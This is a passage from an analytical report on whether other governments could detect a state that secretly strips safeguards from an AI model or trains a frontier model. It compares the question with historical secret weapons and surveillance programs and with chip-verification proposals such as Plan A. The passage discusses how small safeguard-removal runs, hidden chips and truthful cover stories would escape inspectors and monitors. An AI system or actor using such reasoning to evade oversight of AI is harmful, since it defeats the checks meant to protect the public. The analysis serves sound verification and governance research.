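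However, a report made from a bad motive can still be true. At least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had a grudge, and their information still exposed wrongdoing. An office could therefore give less weight to why somebody is reporting and more to whether the report contains details it can check, such as a file's hash, a server's name or the date of a job. An investigator could compare one of these with the company's logs before accusing anybody. Without such details, an allegation that the executives have a secret model would be almost impossible to confirm or disprove.

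## How secret state programs were exposed in the past

Governments have kept large weapons and surveillance programs secret for years, sometimes from their own officials. How long those secrets lasted, and what ended them, is evidence about whether a state could secretly alter an AI model (Case B) or build one (Case C). Each delay in the table runs from the start of the program or, for Natanz, the start of construction.

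| Program | Start | First strong evidence to reach an outsider | Conclusive public evidence | People involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Dimona reactor | 1955 | Tip to the US embassy, 1960 (5 years) | Mordechai Vanunu's photographs, 1986 (31 years) | About 2,700 on site in 1986 |
| Soviet biological weapons after the ban | 1972 | Vladimir Pasechnik's defection, 1989 (17 years) | Russia's admission, 1992 (20 years) | Tens of thousands |
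| South Africa's nuclear bombs | 1974 | Detection of a test site, 1977 (3 years) | Government announcement, 1993 (19 years) | 100, later 300 |
| Iraq's biological weapons | 1985 | Inspectors' accounting, 1995 (10 years) | Iraq's admissions, 1995 (10 years) | No reliable figure |
| Iran's Natanz site | 2001 | US intelligence, by mid-2002 (about 1 year) | Iran's acknowledgment, 2003 (2 years) | No reliable figure |
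| US wiretapping without warrants | 2001 | Press report, 2005 (4 years) | President's confirmation, 2005 (4 years) | About 3,000 with clearance by 2007 |
| US collection of phone records | 2001 | Press report, 2006 (5 years) | Edward Snowden's documents, 2013 (12 years) | Included in the row above |
| China's detention camps in Xinjiang | 2017 | Witnesses and satellite images, 2018 (about 1 year) | Leaked government papers, 2019 (2 years) | Probably many thousands |

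The median delay is four and a half years to the first strong evidence and 11 years to conclusive public evidence. Eight famous cases are too few to support a forecast, and some of the dates are debatable. Natanz, for example, looks like a quick discovery because the count starts with the site's construction, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded in 2003 that Iran had been developing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, for about 18 years.

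South Africa's president dated the country's nuclear explosives program to 1974. Stumpf (1995), who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, says the program was officially for peaceful explosions until about 1977. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes an American intelligence report that dates the start of weapons work to 1973.

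### Discoveries that began with a person

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and expanded its own program at about the same time. Besides five military sites, nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on the weapons under civilian cover, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. This gave outsiders reason to be suspicious, but the Soviet government blamed bad meat. The standard history of the program, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), calls American intelligence on it in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value".

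Pasechnik, the director of one of the main institutes, defected in October 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed a program ten times larger than British and American agencies had estimated. Ken Alibek defected in the fall of 1992. He had been a deputy director of Biopreparat, the civilian organization behind much of the work. Russia had already admitted the violation by then, so Alibek mainly added detail.

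Slides from the University of Maryland (2013) describe how the program limited what its staff were told. Each institute was publicly explained as civilian research and confidentially as defense against germ warfare. Only staff with a special clearance officially knew about the weapons. At Vector, a virus research institute, 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance. One of the program's leading scientists thought only a child could have failed to guess the purpose. Even if he was right, the program stayed secret for 17 years.

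The confidential explanation, that the work was defensive, is the closest parallel to the explanation that a helpful-only AI model is for safety testing. Defensive research needs dangerous germs and much of the same equipment as weapons research, just as safety testing needs a model that refuses nothing. A scientist could believe the explanation or repeat it without believing it.

The discovery of Israel's reactor also began with a person, though he did not mean to expose anything. Israel began exploring nuclear weapons in 1955, signed a secret agreement with France in 1957 and was digging at Dimona, in the Negev desert, by about 1958. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) traces the American discovery to July 1960. An employee of an American company supplying Israel with a small research reactor told embassy staff he had heard from an Israeli oil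 executive that the French were building a much larger one. He thought it was a power station. By December, US intelligence had concluded that making plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of the site, and newspapers had reported its existence.

The Americans had missed earlier clues. In April 1958, the head of Israel's atomic energy commission mentioned an "experimental" reactor, and analysts assumed he meant the small American-supplied one. In June 1959, Norwegian officials told an American official that Norway would sell Israel heavy water, which the Dimona reactor needed. The memo reporting this got lost, and senior officials first saw it in December 1960. An official review concluded that the government could have understood Israel's intentions at least a year earlier if analysts had interpreted these reports properly. Cohen and Burr argue that with two more years' warning,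 the United States might have stopped the project by pressuring France and Norway.

### Witnesses who confirmed a suspicion

In 1986, Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave the London *Sunday Times* photographs from inside the plant. French sources later confirmed his revelations, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. They shocked the public more than the US government. In February 1967, Israeli sources had told the American embassy that a plutonium extraction plant was finished or nearly finished, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*.

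The National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exile group often credited with discovering Natanz, described secret nuclear sites there and at Arak at a press conference in Washington on August 14, 2002, as the Carnegie Endowment recounts. Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) cites reports that American analysts had suspected the site since about late 2001, based on satellite images and purchasing records, and had given the IAEA its coordinates before the press conference. Most of this comes from unnamed officials, who had an interest in appearing well informed, but the IAEA's director confirmed when his agency had received the information.

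The exiles named the right place but wrongly described the enrichment plant there as a factory for nuclear fuel. Their source is uncertain. Arms Control Wonk suggests that somebody leaked the American findings to them, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence supplied the evidence.

Their press conference still mattered because it made the secret public. Iran acknowledged the plant in February 2003 and let inspectors in that month, according to Iran Watch. Over three years, the inspectors found much other undeclared work, including laser enrichment and plutonium separation. The Congressional Research Service (2005) reported that Iranian officials delayed visits, changed their explanations and in one case razed a site.

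In Iraq, accounting pointed to a secret biological weapons program before a defector did. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) was responsible for disarming the country after the 1991 Gulf War. In the fall of 1994, its inspectors compared the equipment and growth media (nutrients for cultivating bacteria) that Iraq had acquired with the uses Iraq had declared. The results strengthened their suspicion that a factory called Al Hakam made biological weapons, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war. This method, which is similar to compute accounting, could work because Iraq had imported tonnes of growth media, far more than its hospitals needed.

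On July 1, 1995, Iraq admitted having run an offensive biological program but denied making weapons, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. Five weeks later, General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq then disclosed documents showing that its chemical program had been larger than it had admitted, and acknowledged that it had made biological weapons. Taylor reported in *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* that the range of weapons surprised many people.

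The journalist Robin Wright told PBS that before Kamel defected, many inspectors had thought Iraq had handed over most of its weapons. His defection therefore changed the outcome, even though the inspectors had already exposed part of the biological program. Some of the defection's effect came from Iraq's own disclosures, since officials in Baghdad could not know how much he would tell.

### Bombs disclosed after they were gone

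In the summer of 1977, Soviet intelligence detected South Africa's preparations for an underground nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert and alerted the United States. By the end of August, *The Washington Post* had quoted an American official who was 99% certain of the site's purpose, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *South Africa's Secret Nuclear Weapons* (1994). South Africa abandoned the site under foreign pressure but continued the program and eventually completed six bombs, which no insider publicly exposed while they existed.

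The program was small, with about 100 employees in the early 1980s and about 300 by 1989, roughly half of whom worked directly on weapons, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Staff worked mainly in a plain building, and managers avoided additions that might attract the attention of intelligence agencies. Stumpf puts the total cost at about $200 million over ten years.

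President F. W. de Klerk ordered workers to dismantle South Africa's nuclear bombs in February 1990, and they finished before inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) arrived in November 1991. The inspectors soon suspected a weapons program because South Africa had declared a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal, but the IAEA's confidentiality rules prevented them from saying so publicly. Leaks followed, and the African National Congress, then in opposition, accused the government of hiding material. De Klerk announced the program's existence on March 24, 1993. His disclosure was only partly voluntary, as he acknowledged that he was under pressure.

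### Governments that knew and kept quiet

A foreign intelligence service can learn of a secret program long before the public does, and may prefer not to reveal it. In May 1990, Britain and the United States privately confronted the Soviet government about its biological weapons program and asked that the matter not be discussed publicly. They did not want to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, according to the University of Maryland slides. Gorbachev denied the program, but Russia later admitted that some production lines had operated until March 1992.

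Officials inside the Soviet government also kept quiet. When Alibek brought the Foreign Ministry a draft reply to the British and Americans, Viktor Karpov, a deputy minister, said he knew none of it was true. The ministry had reasons to want an honest answer, but the military and the security services controlled the program and the information about it.

The United States treated Israel cautiously too. President Eisenhower's officials were angry about Dimona but avoided a confrontation in their last weeks in office. Cohen and Burr report in *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* that President Kennedy insisted on inspections after stage-managed tours for American scientists in 1961 and 1962 raised suspicions. President Nixon eventually accepted Israel's nuclear status as long as it remained secret.

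In Case B, a foreign service that discovered an agency's unrestricted variant might also keep the discovery secret. It could use the knowledge in private negotiations or watch how the agency used the model, and the agency's own citizens might never hear about it.

### American surveillance and the Xinjiang camps

In October 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, began wiretapping some international calls without warrants and collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. *The New York Times* reported the wiretapping in December 2005, about a year after officials first persuaded its editors to hold the story. President George W. Bush confirmed the wiretapping the next day.

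*USA Today* described the NSA's collection of phone records in May 2006, but the government would not confirm the report. The congressional intelligence committees knew about the program. Starting in 2011, two senators hinted that the public would object to it, but secrecy rules prevented them from explaining why. In June 2013, Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a secret court order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. He had been a systems administrator, so he could copy documents about programs he did not work on. Infrastructure engineers at an AI developer might have similar access.

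China began detaining Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps in Xinjiang on a large scale in 2017. Within about a year, researchers had worked out the basic facts about the camps from satellite images, construction contracts and the accounts of former detainees. China first denied that the camps existed and then, in October 2018, called them vocational training centers. Government papers leaked in November 2019 and police files published in May 2022 contradicted this description.

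The police files came from a hacker who broke into police computers. They included photographs of more than 2,800 detainees and instructions to shoot people who tried to escape. Satellite images had already revealed the size and location of many camps, but researchers needed internal documents to establish what officials had ordered.

### Witnesses who were wrong

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball told German officials that he had worked on mobile laboratories for biological weapons. American officials had almost no direct access to him, but Secretary of State Colin Powell presented his claims to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Investigators found no such laboratories after the invasion, and Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had invented them.

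Powell also used information from Kamel without mentioning that Kamel had told inspectors the weapons no longer existed, according to FAIR's *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed*. The Iraq Inquiry confirms that Kamel told them this in 1995 and said he had personally ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons. Kamel was mostly right, but officials left out the part of his account that did not support their case.

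A truthful defector can still be wrong about important details. Alibek claimed that the Soviet Union had prepared to put biological weapons on its SS-18 long-range missiles, but according to the standard history, it never completed or tested such a system.

Governments have also planted false evidence. In the late 1960s, the United States ran a deception operation that implied it had a secret biological weapons program. The same history calls this "a horrendous mistake" because it may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. That effect is uncertain, since none of the available Soviet leadership documents mention the operation. A government could also spread a false rumor that a rival has an unrestricted AI model, perhaps to justify building its own.

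Some of these claims were much easier to check than others. Analysts outside government could buy satellite photographs of Natanz, and Vanunu brought pictures of Dimona. Curveball's laboratories were supposedly on trucks, so an empty site did not disprove his story. A file of model weights is even easier to move than a truck, so an investigator who failed to find one could not be sure it had never existed.

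### Programs missing from the record

The eight programs in the table all became public, so they can't be used to estimate how many others stayed secret. South Africa's nuclear weapons program could have stayed hidden. After it ended, workers decontaminated the main uranium-processing area, removing walls and the concrete floor, so that the government could plausibly deny what had happened there. Several people involved did not believe anyone would ever reveal the program, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

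Leaving out undiscovered programs understates how long secrets last, because the longest-lasting ones are missing from the sample. If every secret program had a 5% chance of exposure each year, the average one would stay secret for 20 years. But a historian who studied a group of such programs 20 years after they began would know about only 64% of them, and those would have stayed secret for about nine years on average.

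However, foreign governments may have learned of some programs earlier than the table suggests, because intelligence agencies often hide what they have found to protect their sources. Official records are also very uneven. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, all contemporary Soviet documents on the offensive biological program remain classified, and most of what historians know comes from the program's former civilian staff. Those staff lacked the clearances to know how the leadership made its decisions.

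### Comparing these programs with an AI project

The next table compares what helped expose the older programs with what the two kinds of AI project would need.

| What helped outsiders | Short removal run | Frontier model from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual construction, as at Dimona and Natanz | None needed | A large data center, or many smaller ones |
| Foreign suppliers, as in Israel and Iraq | None, if the agency already has the chips and weights | Probably suppliers of chips and power equipment |
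| Materials that inspectors could measure | 21 H100-hours | Up to hundreds of millions of H100-hours |
| A large workforce | Fewer than ten people | Hundreds |
| Physical accidents, as at Sverdlovsk | Very unlikely | Unlikely to reveal the model |
| Years of work | Days or weeks | Months of training, plus any construction |

Almost nothing in the middle column would have helped the outsiders who found Dimona, Natanz or the Kalahari test site. Even the shortest delay in the record, about a year, is much longer than the run and its preparation. In Case B, outsiders would therefore probably take longer to notice the run itself than the historical delays suggest.

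The comparison with past programs works better for the period after training. If officials keep using the variant for years, one of them may defect, a systems administrator may copy the prompts, or a hacker may steal them. Vanunu went to the press after leaving his job, and the Xinjiang police files became public years after officers created them. Such evidence could show what the variant was for, but only after its owners had been able to use it for a long time.

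Case C looks much more like the older programs, particularly South Africa's. A few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars could be enough for either project. A frontier cluster would use far more electricity than South Africa's bomb factory did, and satellites now photograph the ground much more often than in 1977. But the state could finish sooner. South Africa took about five years from approving its program to loading its first device with uranium, while building a data center and training a large model in it might take two to three years. If the first strong evidence took four and a half years to emerge, the median in these cases, the model would already be finished.

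The state would also have a more believable cover story. An Israeli official told the American ambassador that the construction at Dimona was a textile plant, a claim that became hard to maintain once photographs showed the reactor's dome. A state with a secret AI project could truthfully say it was building a data center, and outsiders would have to find out what it was training there.

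## Whether a determined state could be caught

A state that owns its chips, controls its own police and is willing to lie to inspectors is the hardest target for any detection method. Whether others could catch it depends partly on how much evidence they need and how soon. For decades, nuclear inspectors have worked with explicit standards for both.

### How nuclear inspectors define success

The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections around two ideas, significant quantity and timely detection. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear bomb. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Timely detection means noticing that this much material is missing before the state could turn it into a weapon. If the material is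 nearly ready for use, that might take days or weeks, so the agency aims to detect a loss within a month. For low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing, it allows a year.

Both ideas rely on the fact that the same plutonium can't be in two places. If a plant's records show 100 kg and inspectors measure 92 kg, they know to look for 8 kg. Copying a weights file leaves the original intact, so no stocktaking can reveal the copy. One complete copy is also about as dangerous as a hundred until somebody has the chips to run them.

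Timely detection is even harder to apply to a file. In the earlier example, 256 H100s removed a model's refusals in five minutes, so a verifier would have to notice the copy and respond within that time. Inspectors can remove plutonium from a country, but taking back a file afterward doesn't work, because the state may have kept another copy and could not prove otherwise even if it were telling the truth.

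The nuclear definitions work better for chips, which inspectors can count. A verifier could treat 100,000 H100s as a significant quantity, because they could repeat Grok 4's training run in nearly five months. Finding the cluster within three months would be timely. The significant quantity for running a million copies of a variant would be at least 12,500 H100s. The verifier would have no warning period in that case, because the variant is useful from its first day.

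### Certainty, suspicion and deterrence

How sure a verifier must be depends on what it wants to do. Certainty requires evidence that the state can't plausibly explain away, such as its own stored prompts. Governments often act on less. A 30% chance that a building contains a secret cluster could justify demanding a visit, but bombing the building on the same evidence would be reckless.

Deterrence can work even if nobody ever finds anything, provided that leaders think exposure is likely enough. In a simple model, a secret project is not worth starting if:

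d > B / (B + C)

Here d is the chance of exposure, B is what the leaders gain if the project stays secret, and C is what they lose if it is exposed. If they would lose three times as much from exposure as they would gain from secrecy, any chance of exposure above 25% should deter them. But leaders who expect a variant to keep them in power for life might think they would gain ten times as much from success as they would lose from exposure, so even a 90% chance of exposure would not deter them.

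Deterrence depends on how likely a state's leaders think exposure is. An intelligence service that hides its best methods may deter fewer projects, even if it catches more of them.

### What researchers expect from an agreement

The main published assessments all find that states could eventually check each other's large AI projects. They differ mostly on how much new technology this would take.

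Baker and colleagues are among the more cautious. They describe six largely independent ways to check an agreement: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. A cheating state would have to get past all six. If each independently had a 40% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%. But the technical methods need substantial research first, and until then a capable state might circumvent them. If only the three methods that rely on people remained, and fear of the police cut each one's chance to 10%, the chance of catching a violation would fall to about 27%. These percentages are invented to illustrate how much the conclusion depends on the unfinished research.

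*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic about timing. It concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, some of them with existing hardware. Checking AI development in data centers could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme would need special-purpose verification hardware in the data centers, plus a separate data center, verified by both sides, for confidential checks.

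Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often make up for missing technology. If no sensor can reliably show what a cluster is doing, a state could let inspectors examine it. They are therefore hopeful, provided governments have a lot of political will. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would require the most access. It would move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities and have intelligence services look for any left outside them.

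These conclusions are more compatible than they seem, because the optimistic ones assume that the state has signed an agreement and admits inspectors. A determined state might do neither. Refusing to sign would attract some suspicion, but states also refuse for ordinary reasons, such as protecting military secrets. Nobody has yet tried any of these systems against a state that was cheating.

### How many chips could stay hidden

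In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2040*. It recommends Plan A, a deal in which the United States and China regulate AI together from the late 2020s. The two countries would jointly control new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move nearly all of them to data centers that both can audit.

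The team expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, put the share of AI computing in large data centers that states could declare at about 99%, and the cost of the initial hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars. Both percentages come from the same project, so neither independently confirms the other.

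A reader in the online discussion of *Plan A* quotes an estimate from the scenario's supplement on covert projects. If both countries acted competently and China began a year before the deal, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". The range is an 80% confidence interval, and the median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

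This forecast assumes a much larger stock of chips than exists today. For 1.5 million H100-equivalents to be no more than 1.4% of the total, the world would need at least 107 million, about seven times as many as customers had received by late 2025. The estimate also sets certainty as the standard for detection. American officials might strongly suspect a much smaller diversion, and could demand an inspection on that basis.

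A reply from the team adds that the 1.5 million is "before accounting for detection", so it measures how many chips a state could collect and is little help in judging how long the project using them would stay secret. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quotes another passage from the scenario, which gives a covert project a less than 10% chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough to win. The chance of detection can't be worked out from this figure alone, because a combined chance of 9% could mean a 50% chance of staying hidden and an 18% chance of being fast enough, or a 12% chance of staying hidden and a 75% chance of being fast enough.

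Much of the confidence in *Introducing Plan A* comes from expecting a covert project to be slow. The paper estimates that cutting research computing tenfold would make rapid AI progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. It calculates that a state with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

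The same reader argued that China might cheat even with a poor chance of winning, because the agreement would slow the United States down. That is a better reason to sign the agreement than to cheat on it, since China would also get the slowdown by complying, and discovery of a secret project could end both the agreement and the slowdown.

Evidence about smuggling gives more reason to doubt that officials could trace 98.5% of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of the country's AI computing. The range is 2% to 11% of the about 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so the uncertainty about this one route is several times larger than the 1.5% that Plan A expects to stay hidden. The two estimates are compatible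 because Plan A's officials could send inspectors to Chinese data centers and Epoch AI's researchers could not. But those inspectors would have to trace chips whose buyers had already deceived the seller or the authorities.

### Large diversions and small runs

These assessments are mostly about whether a state could secretly train or develop powerful AI on a large scale. The next table compares the amounts of computing they discuss with the 256 chips in the safeguard-removal example. The last column assumes that all the chips can work together on one training run.

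| Computing | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the 256 chips | Time to repeat Grok 4's training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short removal run | 256 | 1 | 155 years |
| A million copies of a variant, at least | 12,500 | 49 | 3.2 years |
| 0.1% of the chips delivered by late 2025 | 15,000 | 59 | 2.6 years |
| 1.4% of the chips delivered by late 2025 | 210,000 | 820 | 69 days |
| Epoch AI's median for chips smuggled into China | 660,000 | 2,600 | 22 days |
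| Median diversion in *Plan A* | 1.5 million | 5,900 | 10 days |

A verification system could be a great success by Plan A's standards and still leave a state with almost 6,000 times the chips needed for the short training run. A covert project's slow progress wouldn't prevent such a run either, because a state that removes safeguards starts with a finished model. The argument that a covert project would fall behind applies only if the project has to do its own research.

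The essay introducing the plan concedes that deals between countries that don't trust each other become impossible once people can train dangerous AI on academic-grade hardware, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. It treats this as a problem for later decades, but the problem already exists for removing safeguards from a finished model.

### Combining weak evidence

Other governments are more likely to collect several weak signs of a secret project than one piece of proof. Bayes' rule shows how far such signs can take them. Suppose analysts start with a 5% chance that a state is secretly training a frontier model, which is odds of 1 to 19. They then find a gap in its chip-sales records. If such a gap would appear in 60% of states with a secret project and 15% of states without one, the finding multiplies the odds by four:

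1/19 × 4 = 4/19, or a 17% chance

Next, a human source reports that several well-known AI researchers have left their jobs for an unnamed government institute. If analysts would get such a report in 45% of guilty cases and 15% of innocent ones, it multiplies the odds by three:

4/19 × 3 = 12/19, or a 39% chance

At a 39% probability of guilt, asking for a challenge inspection seems reasonable, but sanctions would punish an innocent state more often than a guilty one. Reaching 95% from the same starting point would take five independent signs, each as strong as the gap in the records.

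The calculation fails if the signs share a source. Suppose the human source never saw the institute and was repeating a rumor that began with the analysts' own report about the missing chips. The second sign then adds nothing, and the right answer is still 17%, but analysts who didn't know this would believe 39%. The exiles who revealed Natanz, the Iranian enrichment site, may similarly have been relying on leaked American findings.

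The signs of safeguard removal are weaker evidence, because an unrestricted model is almost as consistent with lawful work as with a crime. Even several such signs would barely change the analysts' assessment.

### Spies

Espionage doesn't need the state's permission, and a well-placed source can report who ordered a variant and what they ask it to do. If a state has signed no agreement and admits no inspectors, espionage may be the only way to find out.

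*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence collection cheap and accessible, but will also flood the world with disinformation and noise and may undermine the security of electronic communications. It argues that these changes make human sources more important.

In the calculation above, if forged documents became so common that gaps in sales records appeared for 40% of innocent states instead of 15%, finding a gap would multiply the odds by only 1.5. A source inside the project could help analysts work out which documents were real. But the same article warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where case officers, who recruit and meet foreign sources, will operate. Human sources may therefore become both more valuable and harder to run. The article is a forecast, so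 it can't establish how often spies would succeed against an AI project.

A foreign service is much more likely to have a source inside a large project than a small one. Suppose it has recruited one in every 100 people who might join such a project. If recruits are spread at random, the chance of having at least one inside a team of 300 is 95%, but for a team of eight it is only 8%. Leaders would also choose the team of eight much more carefully.

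A spy who finds an unrestricted variant must then prove that it exists. The weights would be the most convincing evidence, but copying them would give a second government an unrestricted model. Stored prompts and answers would be safer to take and would reveal more about the variant's purpose, although the state could call them forgeries.

### Objections to extensive monitoring

Some critics think monitoring could be worse than the risks it is meant to reduce. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog wrote that Plan A would let the American and Chinese governments monitor all computing in real time, and found this at least as frightening as the risks of superintelligent AI. Giving two governments control over the world's AI chips is also an odd way to prevent a few people from using AI to seize power.

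*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the plan mainly regulates chip factories, large buyers and data centers. It compares the rules with those for controlled medicines such as Xanax, whose manufacturers and pharmacies must register and accept inspections. An H100 costs about $40,000, so ordinary computers and phones don't contain anything like one. Training a frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, more than any state could enlist in secret.

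The essay acknowledges that its plan would have real drawbacks. It estimates that chip regulation would go from about average for an American industry to stricter than 95% of industries, though a chip expert the author consulted put the starting point much lower. If production of consumer devices roughly doubled, governments might have to tax the devices or require changes to their chips. The plan would also stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030.

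This reply is fairly convincing for large training runs but much less so for safeguard removal. To find a five-minute job on 256 chips, inspectors would have to watch small clusters at universities and ordinary companies and check what each job was for. A system strict enough to catch most small removal runs would deserve much of the criticism that Plan A receives.

The verifier could also abuse its position. Inspectors might steal trade secrets or note which buildings to attack in a war. Under Plan A, chips would eventually contain software that lets either the United States or China halt their work at any time. Each country could use this to punish cheating, or to threaten the other during an unrelated dispute. Each would have to expect retaliation because both would hold the same power, but smaller countries that depend on those chips could not retaliate in the same way. Scher and colleagues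 concede that their treaty creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they consider the current path riskier.

To spread power, Plan A would require companies to publish their algorithms so that many countries could build comparable models. But the essay acknowledges that a less idealistic government could ban open weights and skip this requirement. That government might also exempt its own intelligence agencies from monitoring, as several existing laws do. An exempt agency could then train whatever it liked and would be able to see everyone else's computing.

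### A state with its own developer

The United States and China have frontier developers within their borders and can contract with them or put legal pressure on them. Neither state needs to steal weights or build a data center, and a helpful-only model may already exist. Foreign governments would probably not detect a training run that removes safeguards. They may not need to, since they can assume that a rival with frontier models also has versions that refuse very little. They can plan their defenses on that assumption, but they still won't know what the rival is doing with those versions.

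People inside the country have a better chance of exposing misuse. The company's staff could object to an order, as Anthropic's leaders did, and an inspector general or a court might eventually examine the records. If only a dozen officials use the variant and the developer cooperates, exposure within a year seems unlikely. It becomes more likely if thousands of officials use it for several years, or if the leadership changes. In China, where auditors and courts have less independence, evidence would more likely come from a defector or a foreign spy than from an official investigation.

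### A state with copied or open weights

A determined state is the least likely to be caught removing safeguards, especially if it starts from an open model. Plan A would stop companies from training new open models but does not include a search for existing copies, so those would remain even if everyone complied fully with the deal. Starting from stolen weights is somewhat riskier for the state, because the developer may notice the theft.

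Detection would depend almost entirely on how the state used the variant. Running a million copies might expose the cluster, though not necessarily what was running on it. If only a few officials used the variant, a human source close to them would be the best hope, but with so few people involved there might never be one.

### A state starting from scratch

A state is most likely to be caught if it has to train its own frontier model. Under an agreement with a good chip inventory and short-notice inspections, a secret cluster of 100,000 H100s would probably raise enough suspicion for other governments to act before training finished. This is much less certain if better algorithms let the state train the model with about 3,700 H100s. The verifier would also need to have counted the chips before the state began hiding them.

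Without an agreement, foreign governments might still find the data center and suspect that the state was training a large model there, but they would have no right to enter, and the state would have broken no international rule by training one. The state could even announce the model, release a version with safeguards, and keep quiet about the version that never had them. Satellite images, sales records and power readings could then all support the announcement, which would be true but incomplete. To learn about the other version, outsiders would again need somebody who had used it.
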